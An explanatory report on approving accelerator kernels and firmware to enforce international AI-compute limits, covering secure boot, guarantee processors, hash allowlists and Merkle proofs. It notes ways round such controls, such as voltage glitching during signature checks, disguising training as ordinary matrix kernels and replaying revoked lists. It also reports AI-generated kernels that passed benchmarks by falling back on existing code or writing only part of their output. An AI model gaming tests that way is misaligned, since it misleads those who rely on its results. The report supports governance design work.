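# Approving the kernels and firmware that run on AI accelerators

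## What would be approved, and what an approval would say

AI accelerators are chips that carry out the parallel arithmetic of artificial intelligence. The best-known kinds are graphics processing units (GPUs) from NVIDIA and tensor processing units (TPUs) from Google. Two sorts of code make an accelerator work. Firmware is the low-level code that starts and manages the chip and the components around it. Kernels are small programs that run on the accelerator itself, each doing one job, such as multiplying two matrices. (They have nothing to do with the kernel of an operating system such as Linux.)

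Researchers have proposed enforcing limits on AI development, especially between states that do not trust each other, by controlling which code an accelerator will run. A trusted processor in front of each chip would let code load only with the consent of an approval authority. This authority is whoever decides which code, or which signers, the processor accepts. Nobody has set one up for accelerator kernels. Whether one could work depends partly on how code gets into the chip and partly on what an approval would certify.

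### From source code to a running kernel

On NVIDIA's chips, a developer usually writes a kernel in an extended form of C++. NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* gives an example kernel of a few lines that adds two lists of numbers. Many copies run at once. Each copy computes its own position in the lists, checks that the position is not past the end, and adds the two numbers there. The source file also contains ordinary code for the CPU, the host machine's general-purpose processor.

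NVIDIA's compiler, NVCC, splits the file and passes the CPU part to an ordinary compiler. It turns the GPU part into PTX, an intermediate code for an idealised GPU. An assembler then translates the PTX into machine code for a real chip, in a file called a cubin. According to NVIDIA's manual for the compiler, NVCC embeds the GPU code in the CPU program as a "fatbinary" image. One image can hold PTX and several cubins for different chips.

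Machine code runs on only a narrow range of chips. NVIDIA gives each GPU design a version number, and a cubin built for version 8.6 will load on a chip of version 8.9 but not on one of version 8.0 or 9.0, the generation called Hopper. PTX runs on a much wider range because the driver, the software on the host machine that controls the GPU, can translate it into machine code when the application starts or first uses the code. A program that a company compiled in 2018 for that year's chips can therefore run in 2025 on a Blackwell chip, from the generation after Hopper. The machine code that runs on the Blackwell chip did not exist when the company shipped the program.

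An authority could approve a kernel's machine code, which is exact but differs from one chip generation to the next. Or it could approve the source or the PTX, but then it would have to trust whatever translates that into machine code. It also couldn't assume that every kernel starts as C++, because Triton, a programming language from OpenAI, generates PTX without it, and some programmers write PTX by hand for inner loops that will run billions of times.

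Once the machine code is in the accelerator's memory, the CPU program launches the kernel, specifying how many copies to run and the sizes and addresses of the data. Training a model consists of a very long series of such launches. The kernel's code does not contain any record of which launch is under way or what the numbers at those addresses represent.

### Firmware, hashes and signatures

Firmware takes a different path, with a check at each step. The checks rest on two cryptographic tools.

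A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. The SHA-256 hash of "abc", for instance, is a 64-character string that begins ba7816bf. Changing the plus sign in the list-adding kernel to a minus sign gives the kernel a new hash with no visible relation to the old one. Anyone who has a file's hash can therefore recognise the file, but can't tell from the hash what the file does.

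A digital signature ties a file to a person or organisation. The signer keeps a private key secret and shares a public key with everyone. To sign a firmware update, a manufacturer hashes it and signs the hash with its private key. A device holding the public key can then confirm that the manufacturer signed that exact update. The check fails if someone alters even one byte after signing.

*FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, a page of the Linux kernel documentation, describes how Hopper and Blackwell GPUs use both tools at start-up. A small security processor on the GPU starts first, from read-only memory. The driver then sends it a message containing the first firmware image's location, a hash, a public key and a signature. The security processor checks the signature and, if it is valid, starts that image, which then authenticates and starts the larger firmware that manages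 the GPU. Engineers call such a sequence a chain of trust.

A public key that arrives in the same message as the firmware would prove little by itself, since an attacker could send their own matching key and signature. The chip needs a fixed reference to check the key against. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a reference built into the silicon, called an on-die root of trust. The GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and hardware then prevents any change to the loaded firmware until the next reset.

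The same machinery supports the more ambitious trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area that runs code privately and can prove which code it ran. For example, an AI company may refuse to show its model to a government laboratory, while the laboratory refuses to show the company its test questions. Both can send their material, encrypted, into the protected area, where a program they have both read beforehand runs the test. Only the score comes out, with a signature linking it to that program. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential evaluations using this kind of technology with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. A GPU cannot provide such an environment alone. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) lists the CPU features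 that NVIDIA's version depends on, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV, which isolate a virtual machine from the rest of the host.

### What gets checked today

Firmware already passes through an approval system, and the approver is normally the manufacturer. Baker and colleagues add that if states did not trust the manufacturer, it might be feasible to revoke its keys and have a verifier the states choose approve firmware instead. Some devices also have rollback protection, which blocks older firmware versions to keep known flaws from coming back.

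These checks can fail. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the most common physical attack, in which the attacker replaces the firmware and then disturbs the chip's voltage just as it verifies the signature, so that a bad signature passes. Baker and colleagues list NVIDIA, Apple and SpaceX among the companies whose secure boot has failed. Even so, an outsider who wants to run unsigned firmware on a current data-centre GPU has to defeat some protection first.

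An outsider does not need a signature to run a new kernel. NVIDIA's documentation on loading GPU code lists conditions for compatibility between the code and the chip, but no signature requirement. That omission would be weak evidence on its own, but NVIDIA's practice supports it. The company encourages other developers to build compilers that emit PTX, publishes the instruction set so that people can write it by hand, and ships a driver that generates new machine code on the user's own machine. None of that would work if each new kernel had to wait for an outside signature. Petrie and Aarne similarly contrast signed firmware with software, which "can be easily modified or replaced".

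Signature checks cover some of the software on the host machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a motherboard that holds certificates and halts start-up if the operating system's loader lacks a valid signature. They also describe checks on the operating system and the hardware drivers. As far as the vendor's documents show, the developer alone decides what the driver then loads onto the accelerator.

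Trusted execution environments still give outside bodies no say in what the user runs. When NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper GPU, starts in its confidential mode, it produces an attestation report, a signed set of measurements that the user can check before going ahead. The report protects the user, who wants to keep code and data from the owner of the machine.

### The guarantee processor

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device that could give an outside body a say in which kernels run. The device, called a guarantee processor, is programmable and has an open-source design. It shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the accelerator, sits between the accelerator and everything outside, and can read the data and instructions that pass in either direction. It could also enforce rules set by anyone from the chip's owner alone to a quorum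 of states. To control kernels, it would act at the host interface, the connection over which the CPU sends the accelerator its code and data. It would hold each arriving kernel, compare it with what the approval authority accepts, and then decide whether to pass it on or block it, a decision called admission.

Where a guarantee processor sits affects whether it can stop an unapproved kernel from loading. Petrie and Aarne call a guarantee processor on the data path an "interlock" and want it to be the only way for data and instructions to enter the accelerator. But the version they think outsiders could build soonest replaces the network card, which carries traffic between machines, and kernels normally come from the CPU in the same machine. A guarantee processor on the network card might detect an unapproved kernel by reading the accelerator's memory, but it would also need control of the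 host interface to stop the kernel from loading.

### What the proposals contain

The most exact rule in Petrie and Aarne's report, given as pseudocode, covers updates to the guarantee processor itself. The device hashes the update, ignores signatures from unlisted parties and repeat signatures from the same party, verifies the rest, and accepts the update once k of the n listed parties have signed. They suggest that replacing the whole system might take a supermajority, while adjusting a number within an agreed range might take fewer signatures. An update may also change who can approve later updates. To stop owners from ignoring new versions, the device could require a new licence from time to time, each specifying the oldest version still allowed. These rules specify who must sign but not what the signers should examine first, and they apply to the guarantee processor's own code, not to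 the kernels that developers send to the accelerator.

Petrie and Aarne discuss four kinds of check for those workloads. Two rely on logs for later audit or on developers declaring their computations. The other two are closer to approval. In automated scanning, the guarantee processor classifies a workload from its code, power use, memory patterns and communication. Honest developers need not do anything unless the classifier makes a mistake, but a developer who does not mind being caught can keep altering a forbidden workload until it passes. In the framework approach, developers can reach the hardware only through a limited set of functions, which makes some forbidden workloads impossible to write. Developers would have to adapt their work to those limits, and a framework adapted from an existing tool such as the machine-learning library PyTorch could introduce vulnerabilities, because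 the tool's programmers may not have designed it to withstand attack.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers a much wider range of mechanisms and rates each one. Five of them would put an authority between the developer and the chip.

| Entry in Scher and Thiergart | What the authority would do | Feasibility | Time to design and implement |
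|---|---|---|---|
| Workload approval | Approve each workload in advance; chips work only with a valid signature | Medium | 2–5 years |
| Software and firmware restrictions | Limit chips to approved functions, for example no training across more than 16 GPUs | Medium | 2–5 years |
| Allow list operation stack | Issue the GPU-level code for certified uses, such as running one named model on one type of server | Medium | 2–5 years |
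| Disallow list operation stack | Block particular operations, such as those used only in training | Low | 2–15 years |
| Inspectors reviewing code | Read the developer's code | Medium | 1–2 years |

A "medium" rating means that the mechanism needs some new technology, which fewer than 200 experts could probably develop in a year. Every estimate assumes political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call these assumptions very optimistic and say they have low confidence in most of the figures.

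Their notes on the individual entries are more useful than the ratings. They warn that the verifier may find workload approval difficult "without substantial access to algorithms". This condition is awkward because AI companies, and the states behind them, want to hide their algorithms from each other more than anything else. For software and firmware restrictions, they see the main difficulty as stopping someone determined from getting round the limits, especially if the chips do not also need regular new licences. They think the disallow list may be impossible. If it worked, it would probably require replacing the AI software stack with approved libraries and barring developers from writing code outside them.

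None of these proposals designs the institution that would approve the code. Scher and Thiergart write of "a verifier" or "an international authority", and Petrie and Aarne count signatures, but they do not work out who would employ the reviewers, what standard the reviewers would apply to a kernel, how quickly they would have to answer, or what a developer could do about a refusal. Another report in the flexible-guarantees series discusses how states might agree on updates to the guarantee processor, but those decisions are rarer than decisions about the code developers load in their ordinary work.

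### Four things an approval could assert

Approval is a vaguer word than it seems, because a signature on a kernel could stand for any of four claims.

The weakest claim an approval could make is that the code is byte-for-byte what someone submitted. A hash is enough to establish this, whether the kernel is harmful or harmless.

A claim about origin states that a specific compiler, with specific settings, built the machine code from specific source code. Reviewers would care about this because source is much easier to read than machine code, and a developer could otherwise show them one program and load another. To support the claim, the authority could repeat the build and compare hashes, or rely on a build inside protected hardware that produces signed evidence of the inputs and outputs.

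The approver could also assert that the kernel is safe for the machine, meaning that it will not damage the hardware, access memory it shouldn't, or turn off the guarantee processor's checks. To establish this, someone has to examine what the code does, but only for one program on one chip.

Governments want an approval to certify compliance with a rule about AI development. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes prohibiting any training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

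In a hypothetical case, a developer submits the machine code for a plain kernel that multiplies two N × N matrices. Each of the N² entries in the result needs N multiplications and about as many additions, so one launch takes roughly 2N³ operations. The authority records the code's hash, rebuilds the kernel from source and gets identical bytes. A reviewer reads the source and finds that the kernel reads the two input matrices, writes the result, stops after a fixed number of steps and touches nothing else. The claims about identity, origin and the safety of the machine all hold.

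The authority cannot determine from any of this work whether the kernel complies with the rule. With N at 8,192, one launch performs about 1.1 × 10^12 operations. A training run made up of nothing else would reach the monitoring threshold after about 9 billion launches and the prohibition after about 900 billion. The kernel's bytes are the same in every launch. The training run can also spread its launches over thousands of accelerators, so that no single chip comes near the limit. Petrie and Aarne similarly observe that each accelerator, viewed in isolation, may appear to be doing standard matrix multiplications.

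A matrix multiplication kernel also doesn't show whether anyone is training a model. When a trained model is in use, a typical layer multiplies its input X by its weights W. During training, the layer also multiplies the transpose of X by an error signal G, to find out how the weights should change, and G by the transpose of W, to pass the error back to the previous layer. If the program first lays out the transposed matrices in memory, the same kernel can compute all three products, and only the addresses and sizes that the CPU passes at launch differ. This similarity is why Scher and Thiergart doubt that anyone could block backpropagation, the procedure that produces these error signals.

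The purpose of some kernels is clear from what they compute. A kernel that applies a standard formula for updating weights has little use outside training, so an authority could refuse to approve it. That would catch a careless developer, but a determined one could build the same update from ordinary additions and multiplications. The authority could hardly refuse to approve kernels for those operations without also stopping people from using existing models.

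Seeing more than one kernel helps only to a limited extent. Baker and colleagues consider a verifier who has the developer's declared code and samples of the kernels and other data entering a cluster's accelerators. They call checking that the cluster ran that code and nothing else "an unsolved problem". They also separate the technical rule from its purpose, since proof that a model used fewer than some number of operations does not show that the limit made anyone safer.

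The allow list in Scher and Thiergart's table gets closer to compliance because it approves something larger than a kernel. Their example of a certified operation is inference, the use of a finished model, with the Llama 70B model on a DGX H100 server, and the authority would issue the code for that whole job. The guarantee processor would still have to allow the kernels only as parts of that job, with that model's weights. If it checked them one at a time, the developer could recombine them into a training run. A company with a new training method would have nothing on the list to use, and would have to show the authority how the method works to get it certified.

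## How many kernels and firmware images there are, and how fast they change

The best counts of accelerator kernels come from researchers who collected them for other reasons. Gai (2026), in *Learning Exact NVIDIA SASS Encoders with F2 Linear Algebra*, set out to build an assembler, a tool for writing machine code directly, because NVIDIA does not offer one for its recent data-centre chips. This required a large sample of cubins, the compiled machine-code files, which Gai took from widely used libraries and deduplicated by SHA-256 hash. An authority that listed approved files would also list them by hash, so Gai's totals are close to the number of entries it would need.

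For Hopper chips, Gai found 1,551 distinct files in eight libraries. Of these, 1,108 came from TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's software for running language models, and 239 came from vLLM, an open-source program for the same job. NVIDIA's math libraries added 1,157 files for Blackwell and 517 for Rubin, the generation after it.

Most files hold many kernels. Those 3,225 files contain 150,308 sections of executable code, or about 47 per file, and each section is roughly one kernel. *CuLifter* (2026), which describes a tool for translating GPU machine code into a form that is easier to analyse, reports 11,977 kernels in 650 files, or about 18 per file.

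FlashInfer, a library of kernels for running language models, accounts for 88 per cent of the roughly 38,000 files in Gai's collection, which covers three generations of one manufacturer's chips. Version 0.6.13 of FlashInfer has 13,646 files for one Blackwell target and 1,952 for a closely related chip, and Gai collected another 17,999 FlashInfer files for Rubin. The total is an undercount because the Hopper set leaves out NVIDIA's mathematical libraries and Gai had no access to the kernels that companies keep to themselves.

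### How much of this code one job needs

An authority might shorten its list by approving only the code that people use. *The Hidden Bloat in Machine Learning Systems* (Zhang and Ali-Eldin, 2025) measured how much code that is for ten workloads on four frameworks (PyTorch, TensorFlow, vLLM and Transformers). The tests covered more than 300 shared libraries, which are files of compiled code that several programs can use. The models ranged from an image classifier with 4.3 million parameters to Llama 2 with 7 billion. The main tests ran on an NVIDIA T4, an older and smaller GPU.

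A program has to look up a kernel by name before launching it for the first time. Zhang and Ali-Eldin's tool recorded these look-ups, found the compiled files that held those kernels, blanked out the other files and ran the job again. The outputs were essentially the same, so the job had not needed the blanked code.

The libraries for each workload held 1.1 to 2.3 gigabytes of GPU code in 7,165 to 15,081 compiled files. Each workload needed only 1 to 3 per cent of the files, but these were large and made up between a quarter and a third of the code by size. They included kernels that the workload never launched, because the tool kept a whole file if the workload used any kernel in it.

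The list is short for one fixed job. Running Llama 2 on vLLM involved 7,690 files, of which the job needed about 230. Much of this reduction requires no knowledge of the job, because more than 80 per cent of the unnecessary files were for other generations of chip. Leaving those out would have cut the total to roughly 1,100. On the newer H100, the same job needed about 850 files.

Workloads that run different models have few GPU kernels in common. Zhang and Ali-Eldin compared the kernels that five workloads used from PyTorch's main GPU library. For each pair, they divided the number of kernels that both workloads used by the number that at least one used. Training and running the same image classifier gave an overlap of 42 per cent, but the overlap between workloads with different models never exceeded 13 per cent. For CPU code, the overlap was at least 73 per cent for every pair. A data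 centre that serves one model could therefore manage with a short list of approved kernels, but a research laboratory that keeps trying new designs would keep requesting additions, and its list would grow towards everything in the libraries for its chips.

The number of kernels a guarantee processor would have to check also depends on how a program loads its code. Some programs load every kernel at start-up, while others load each kernel when they first need it. Because the processor checks kernels as they are loaded, a program that loads them all at start-up would make it check kernels that the job never runs. Developers could avoid this by loading kernels only when needed, or by stripping unused code from the libraries beforehand. Zhang and Ali-Eldin's tool took between 6 and 12 minutes to strip the libraries for the Llama 2 jobs on the T4.

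### Why one source produces so many files

Developers compile the same kernel many times because the fastest machine code depends on the chip and on the shape and format of the data. *A Few Fit Most* (2025) defines a kernel variant as a kernel compiled with one combination of parameters, such as tile size (the size of the blocks into which the kernel divides a matrix). On some devices, a matrix-multiplication kernel has more than a million possible combinations. Developers ship only a small fraction of these, but that can still be a large number. NVIDIA says that compiling thousands of unnecessary matrix-multiplication variants takes several hours, and it offers a tool that predicts which few are worth compiling.

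A made-up example shows how the numbers multiply. Attention is the step in which a language model works out how much each word bears on the others. Suppose an attention kernel supports 4 head sizes (the lengths of the lists of numbers it compares), 2 number formats and 2 masking modes, which determine whether a word can draw on the words after it. Its developer wants it to run on 3 chip generations, in both the forward pass that produces an answer and the backward pass that training requires. If every combination gets its own compiled variant, the source produces

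4 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 96 variants.

A fifth head size would add 24 variants, and a fourth chip generation would add 32. A new compiler version could change the machine code of all 96 even if the source stayed the same. The example is small compared with real kernels. It has 32 variants per chip generation, while Gai found 72 compiled files for Hopper alone in FlashAttention, the best-known attention kernel.

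Packaging further increases the number of files but doesn't necessarily change the code that the accelerator runs. Hugging Face's *🤗 Kernels* (2026) describes a service where developers vetted by the company can distribute kernels. Each package has a compatibility label, such as torch212-cxx11-cu130-aarch64-linux. This label specifies PyTorch 2.12, a convention for compiled C++, NVIDIA's CUDA 13.0 software, an Arm processor and Linux. It does not specify a GPU model. Two other labels in the example, torch210-cu128-x86_64-windows and torch211-cu128-x86_64-windows, differ only in the PyTorch version, so the packages could contain identical GPU code.

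An authority that hashed only the code that reaches the accelerator could approve that code once, instead of twice as it would if it hashed whole packages. The labels don't separate packaging from GPU code perfectly, though. A new CUDA version brings a new compiler, which may produce different machine code, and labels containing "metal" refer to Apple's graphics system.

Engineers can also reduce the number of variants. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta moved the training of its recommendation models onto AMD GPUs. A single model may multiply matrices of thousands of different shapes. The engineers redesigned AMD's matrix-multiplication kernels so that one kernel could perform as well as several specialised ones had before. They also replaced stored tables of the best settings with a formula that picks settings in microseconds and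 achieves 93 per cent of the performance of exhaustive tuning. An authority would find the kernels in such a library much easier to list than those in FlashInfer.

### How fast kernels change

Every new version of a library can replace many of its compiled files. Zhang and Ali-Eldin's 2025 paper used PyTorch 2.3.1 and vLLM 0.6.3. By July 2026 Hugging Face's labels had reached PyTorch 2.12, and a benchmark from later that year used vLLM 0.26.0. Some kernels never appear in a release, because PyTorch's compiler, Inductor, can merge several operations into a new kernel while a program is running. The code for such a kernel does not exist when an authority draws up its list.

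AI agents have sped up the writing of kernels too. *KernelEvolve* (2026), by a team at Meta, explains why the company wanted agents for this work. Meta runs its models on NVIDIA and AMD chips and on its own MTIA accelerators. An expert needs two to eight weeks to optimise one kernel for one of these platforms, and a new hardware generation arrives every 12 to 18 months. Meta has more than 8,000 kernels in Triton alone, which has overtaken CUDA as its main kernel language.

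In Meta's system, also called KernelEvolve, a language model proposes a kernel. The system compiles it, compares its output with PyTorch's, measures its speed and uses the results to prompt the next attempt. In tests, it produced correct kernels for all 160 standard PyTorch operations tried on each of three hardware platforms (480 cases), and it solved all 250 problems in KernelBench, a public benchmark. Development time fell from weeks to hours, and Meta uses the resulting kernels in production for hundreds of models.

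Zhang, Rahman and their colleagues built on KernelEvolve for the AMD work, adding written instructions for AMD's chips. They applied the agents to dozens of production Triton kernels and report that the agents succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time and cut development time by a factor of about ten. One attention kernel took twice as long on AMD's chip as on NVIDIA's. An agent found that many threads were competing to update the same numbers in memory, rewrote the kernel to avoid this, and cut its running time from 32 to 14 milliseconds.

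A guarantee processor would encounter far more kernels than the developer keeps, unless the authority exempted some machines for testing. An agent has to run its candidates on an accelerator to test them, and KernelEvolve is meant to support searches of hundreds or thousands of steps per kernel. Agents can also change a kernel after compilation, which gives the file a new hash. Gai designed the assembler partly for this purpose, and cites an earlier system that sped up a set of language-model kernels by 9 per cent on average just by reordering their machine instructions.

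Many AI-written kernels do not run correctly in a complete model without changes. In *FastKernels*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five agents the kernels behind 11 models and asked for faster ones. The agents spent 6,900 hours in total, and three of them took a median of 6 to 12 hours per operation. Tested one at a time, the kernels from four of the agents averaged between 1.6 and 6.6 times the speed of the production versions, depending on the agent and the type of operation. When the researchers put each agent's winning kernels into the complete models, only 22 of the 110 combinations ran correctly without changes.

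Most of the failures with a known cause came from conflicts with the compiler or from data shapes that the isolated tests had not covered. Other kernels passed every isolated test but still ruined the model's output; an image generator, for instance, produced only textures. Once the researchers had removed the faulty kernels, no agent averaged a speed-up of more than 1.25 times, and language models ran within 6 per cent of their original speed.

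This is consistent with Meta's perfect score, since the 480 cases tested operations separately. But pass rates on such tests can overstate the agents' ability. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026), from Alibaba, found that many apparent successes were programs that had fallen back on PyTorch's existing kernels. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) reports a kernel that scored as 283 times faster than the original because it wrote only 0.3 per cent of its output.

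A high failure rate means more submissions to an authority, because developers will send in repaired versions of kernels that it has already approved. Kernels from better agents would need fewer repairs, but developers would then have more reason to use those agents.

### Firmware

Firmware is easier to count because NVIDIA publishes a table with each release. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* lists 25 entries for a server with eight Blackwell GPUs. Six are for the tray that holds the GPUs, including the code that starts them and the code for the switches that link them. The other 19 are for the rest of the machine, including the remote management controller, power supplies and storage drives. Some entries are alternatives, such as power supplies from two makers, so an individual server needs fewer than 25. But an earlier edition, *Version 25.02.6*, also lists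 firmware for three network cards.

The parts come from at least eight companies besides NVIDIA, including Broadcom, Intel, Samsung and Micron, but customers get the main update as a single archive that NVIDIA puts together. The same images then go into every server of that model.

If the version numbers give the year and month, the last three releases came in December 2025, March 2026 and July 2026. At least six components changed between March and July, based on a comparison of the July table with NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.1*. Seven others had the same version in July 2026 as in February 2025. At three or four releases a year, an authority would have to examine around 20 new images annually for this server.

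Operators have their own reasons to avoid more frequent firmware updates. The July release takes over an hour to install on the motherboard side and another 11 minutes on the GPU side. According to NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide*, some components also will not use their new firmware until someone cuts all power to the server. Loading a new kernel does not interrupt the server in this way.

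Larger systems have more kinds of component. NVIDIA's software inventory for the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, has separate entries for the compute nodes, power shelves, switches and network cards. But the number of images depends on how many hardware designs are in use, not on how many chips each customer has. If the world's AI data centres used 20 designs, each with 25 images and 20 changes a year, an authority would have to approve 500 images at first and then about 400 a year. A single version of FlashInfer has more than 30 times as many compiled files for Blackwell.

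### Three units an authority could approve

An authority's workload would depend on whether it approves each compiled file, each source family (a kernel's source and all the variants that developers compile from it), or each signer.

| Unit | Kernels | Firmware for one DGX B200 server |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled file | About 38,000 in Gai's collection, and more with private code | About 25, with around 20 new ones a year |
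| Source family | Several hundred to run most public models; many thousands with private code | About 25 |
| Signer | Probably dozens, perhaps a few hundred | NVIDIA alone, or at least nine if each supplier signs its own |

The figure of several hundred source families comes from Oliaro and colleagues. Their benchmark has 337 tasks smaller than a whole model, each corresponding to an operation or a block of operations. These are enough to rebuild 472 of the 499 model designs in Hugging Face's Transformers library. However, they merged nearly identical operations and covered only running models, so training would add more. Private code can raise the total much further, since Meta has 8,000 Triton kernels.

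Agarwal and colleagues found that transformers, the type of model behind most chatbots, spend 80 to 86 per cent of their running time in two families of kernels, NVIDIA's matrix-multiplication library and FlashAttention. An authority could start with those two and cover most of the time a chip spends running these models. It would still have to decide about the rest, because a model will not run if the guarantee processor blocks any kernel the model needs.

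The number of signers is the least certain of the three, because it depends on whom the authority would accept. NVIDIA and seven other projects produced nearly all the files that Gai collected. Other chip makers and companies like Meta and Alibaba that write their own kernels would also need to sign. One certificate for Meta could cover all 8,000 of its Triton kernels and every candidate kernel its agents generate, but the authority would then rely on Meta to know what was in them.

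## Listing the hash of every approved file

An authority that did not want to rely on developers to know what was in their kernels could approve compiled files one at a time. It would issue a hash allowlist, a signed list of the hashes of every file that may load. The guarantee processor would hash each incoming file and block it unless its hash was on the list.

This design's main strength is that nobody has to trust whoever wrote the code. If a file's hash is on the list, the file is the one that the authority examined, no matter who wrote it or how it reached the machine. Someone who stole a vendor's signing key still couldn't get a new kernel past the check. The list is also easy to audit, because each approval is a separate entry that an inspector can question, and two rival states can compare their copies to confirm that they are enforcing the same rules.

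### From submission to loading

A developer would submit the compiled file, along with any source code or test results the authority asked for. The authority would compute the hash itself, since a developer could otherwise show reviewers one file and supply the hash of another. If the reviewers were satisfied, the authority would add the hash to the list and sign the new version of the list. The authority could require signatures from several parties, as Petrie and Aarne propose for updates to the guarantee processor.

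The signed list could be sent over any network, because changing it would invalidate the signature. It would not need to be secret either, although outsiders can recognise popular code from its hashes. *Penrose* (2025) makes this point about sequences of kernels.

When a program loaded a kernel, the guarantee processor would hash the code and look for a match in the approved list. It would then have to stop anyone from changing the code in the accelerator's memory, since otherwise the code that runs might not be the code it checked. *WarpGuard* (2026) describes a research prototype that does a similar job in software. The prototype hashes each GPU kernel, along with every function the kernel can reach, before launch and stores the result to avoid rehashing on later launches.

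The authority would also have to decide which bytes to hash. The driver unpacks a cubin before loading it and may fill in memory addresses the compiler left open, so the code that reaches the chip can differ from the code in the file. *WarpGuard* avoids this problem by hashing only the position and operation of each instruction, but an attacker could then change the numbers an instruction works on without changing the hash. A safer method would be to send the guarantee processor the whole file and let it fill in the addresses after the check.

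### How much the device must store

A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, so a list of one million hashes takes up 32 megabytes. That is less than 3 per cent of the size of the GPU code that Zhang and Ali-Eldin found in the libraries for any one of their workloads. Hashes for the roughly 38,000 files in Gai's collection would take up 1.2 megabytes. If the list is sorted, finding one hash among a million takes about 20 comparisons, because each comparison rules out half of the remaining hashes.

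A small security chip may not have even 32 megabytes to spare. With a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one, the chip needs to store only 32 bytes. Suppose the authority has approved four files, A, B, C and D. It hashes each file, then joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the pair. It does the same for C and D. It then joins the two resulting hashes and hashes them to get the root hash, which it signs.

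The chip stores only the root. To load file C, the host machine sends the file with a short proof consisting of the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The chip hashes C, hashes the result together with the hash of D, then hashes that together with the combined hash of A and B. If the final hash equals the stored root, C is on the list. The chip doesn't have to trust the host, because nobody knows how to construct a false proof that produces the stored root.

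Each doubling of the list adds one hash to the proof. With a list of one million files (about 2²⁰), the proof for each file contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Every change to the list changes the root and invalidates old proofs, but the host can keep the full list on an ordinary disk and compute new proofs when it needs them, so storage is not the main limit on a list of allowed code.

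### NVIDIA's allowlist for vision programs

The closest working system is for a different kind of accelerator. The Programmable Vision Accelerator (PVA) is an image-processing engine in NVIDIA's Jetson modules and in vehicle computers that run its DRIVE OS software. NVIDIA's *VPU Application Signing* describes how an administrator can limit which programs the PVA runs. When a user tries to register a program, the driver looks for it in a database and rejects it if it isn't there. NVIDIA calls the database entries "cryptographic signatures", but they appear to work as hashes, because a script generates them from the program files and the instructions don't mention a signing key.

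Making a list takes almost no effort. NVIDIA's build tools automatically list every program they compile, and the script that does this can also merge lists from separate builds. Libraries can come with their own lists. NVIDIA's *Getting Started*, a guide to its PVA Solutions library, tells users to deploy the library's allowlist to the device.

On a Jetson module, an administrator copies each list into a folder and runs a command that combines them. A container, which packages a program with the software it needs, can include a list that applies only while the container is running. On production systems that use the QNX Safety operating system, the list is part of the start-up image, so an administrator who wants to change it has to rebuild the image and write it to the device again.

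The check is now off unless an administrator turns it on, according to the current edition of NVIDIA's *PVA Authentication*. An earlier edition describes it as on by default, and *VPU Application Signing* dates the change to version 2007 of the driver. NVIDIA does not give a reason, though both editions of *PVA Authentication* warn that programs may fail if their signatures are registered incorrectly.

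This system is good evidence that developers can generate and merge lists automatically and that a driver can enforce them. It is much weaker evidence about approval by an outside body, because nobody has to review a program before listing it, and the person who controls the machine can add any program or switch the check off with one command. A guarantee processor would have to prevent its owner from doing either.

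### Reference values for GPU firmware

NVIDIA already publishes something close to a hash list for firmware. Whenever it builds a GPU driver or a VBIOS (the firmware that starts the GPU), it also produces a Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM). According to NVIDIA's *RIM Introduction*, this file contains the values a verifier should expect in a GPU's attestation report. NVIDIA signs the manifests, each of which applies to a single version, and hosts them on a public service. The example in NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* uses SHA-384, which is in the same family as SHA-256 but produces a longer hash.

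The service also covers switches and network cards. IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API*, a page on the wiki of the Internet's main standards body, examines the manifest for one network card firmware release, which contains only five measurements, four of them hashes. An authority could adopt such manifests with little extra work.

The manifests don't cover compute kernels. According to a reply in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the "driver" values describe firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, not the driver program on the host. The manifests also only help a verifier decide whether to trust the machine.

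Companies that run confidential GPU systems have to keep their reference values up to date. They typically encrypt a model and release the key only to a machine whose measurements match those values. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* tells them to update the values after any firmware or driver update, before they release keys for production. If they change the virtual machine's image, they should record the new measurements, approve the change and keep the old values in case they need to roll back.

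Exact matching sometimes rejects a machine that works properly. NVIDIA permanently disabled faulty memory channels on certain Hopper GPUs, which changed the GPUs' measurements. Drivers older than r550.127.05 did not recognise the new values, so attestation could fail. NVIDIA advised customers to upgrade the driver and said the failures did not indicate a security breach. An approval authority would need staff who could tell a repair from an attack quickly enough to keep the machines in use.

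### Withdrawing an approval

Revocation means withdrawing an approval after someone finds a flaw or steals a key. With an allowlist, the authority leaves the file's hash out of the next version. But the previous version still has a valid signature, so an owner who wanted to run the withdrawn file could give the guarantee processor the old list. A Merkle tree has the same weakness, because the old root and the old proof still match.

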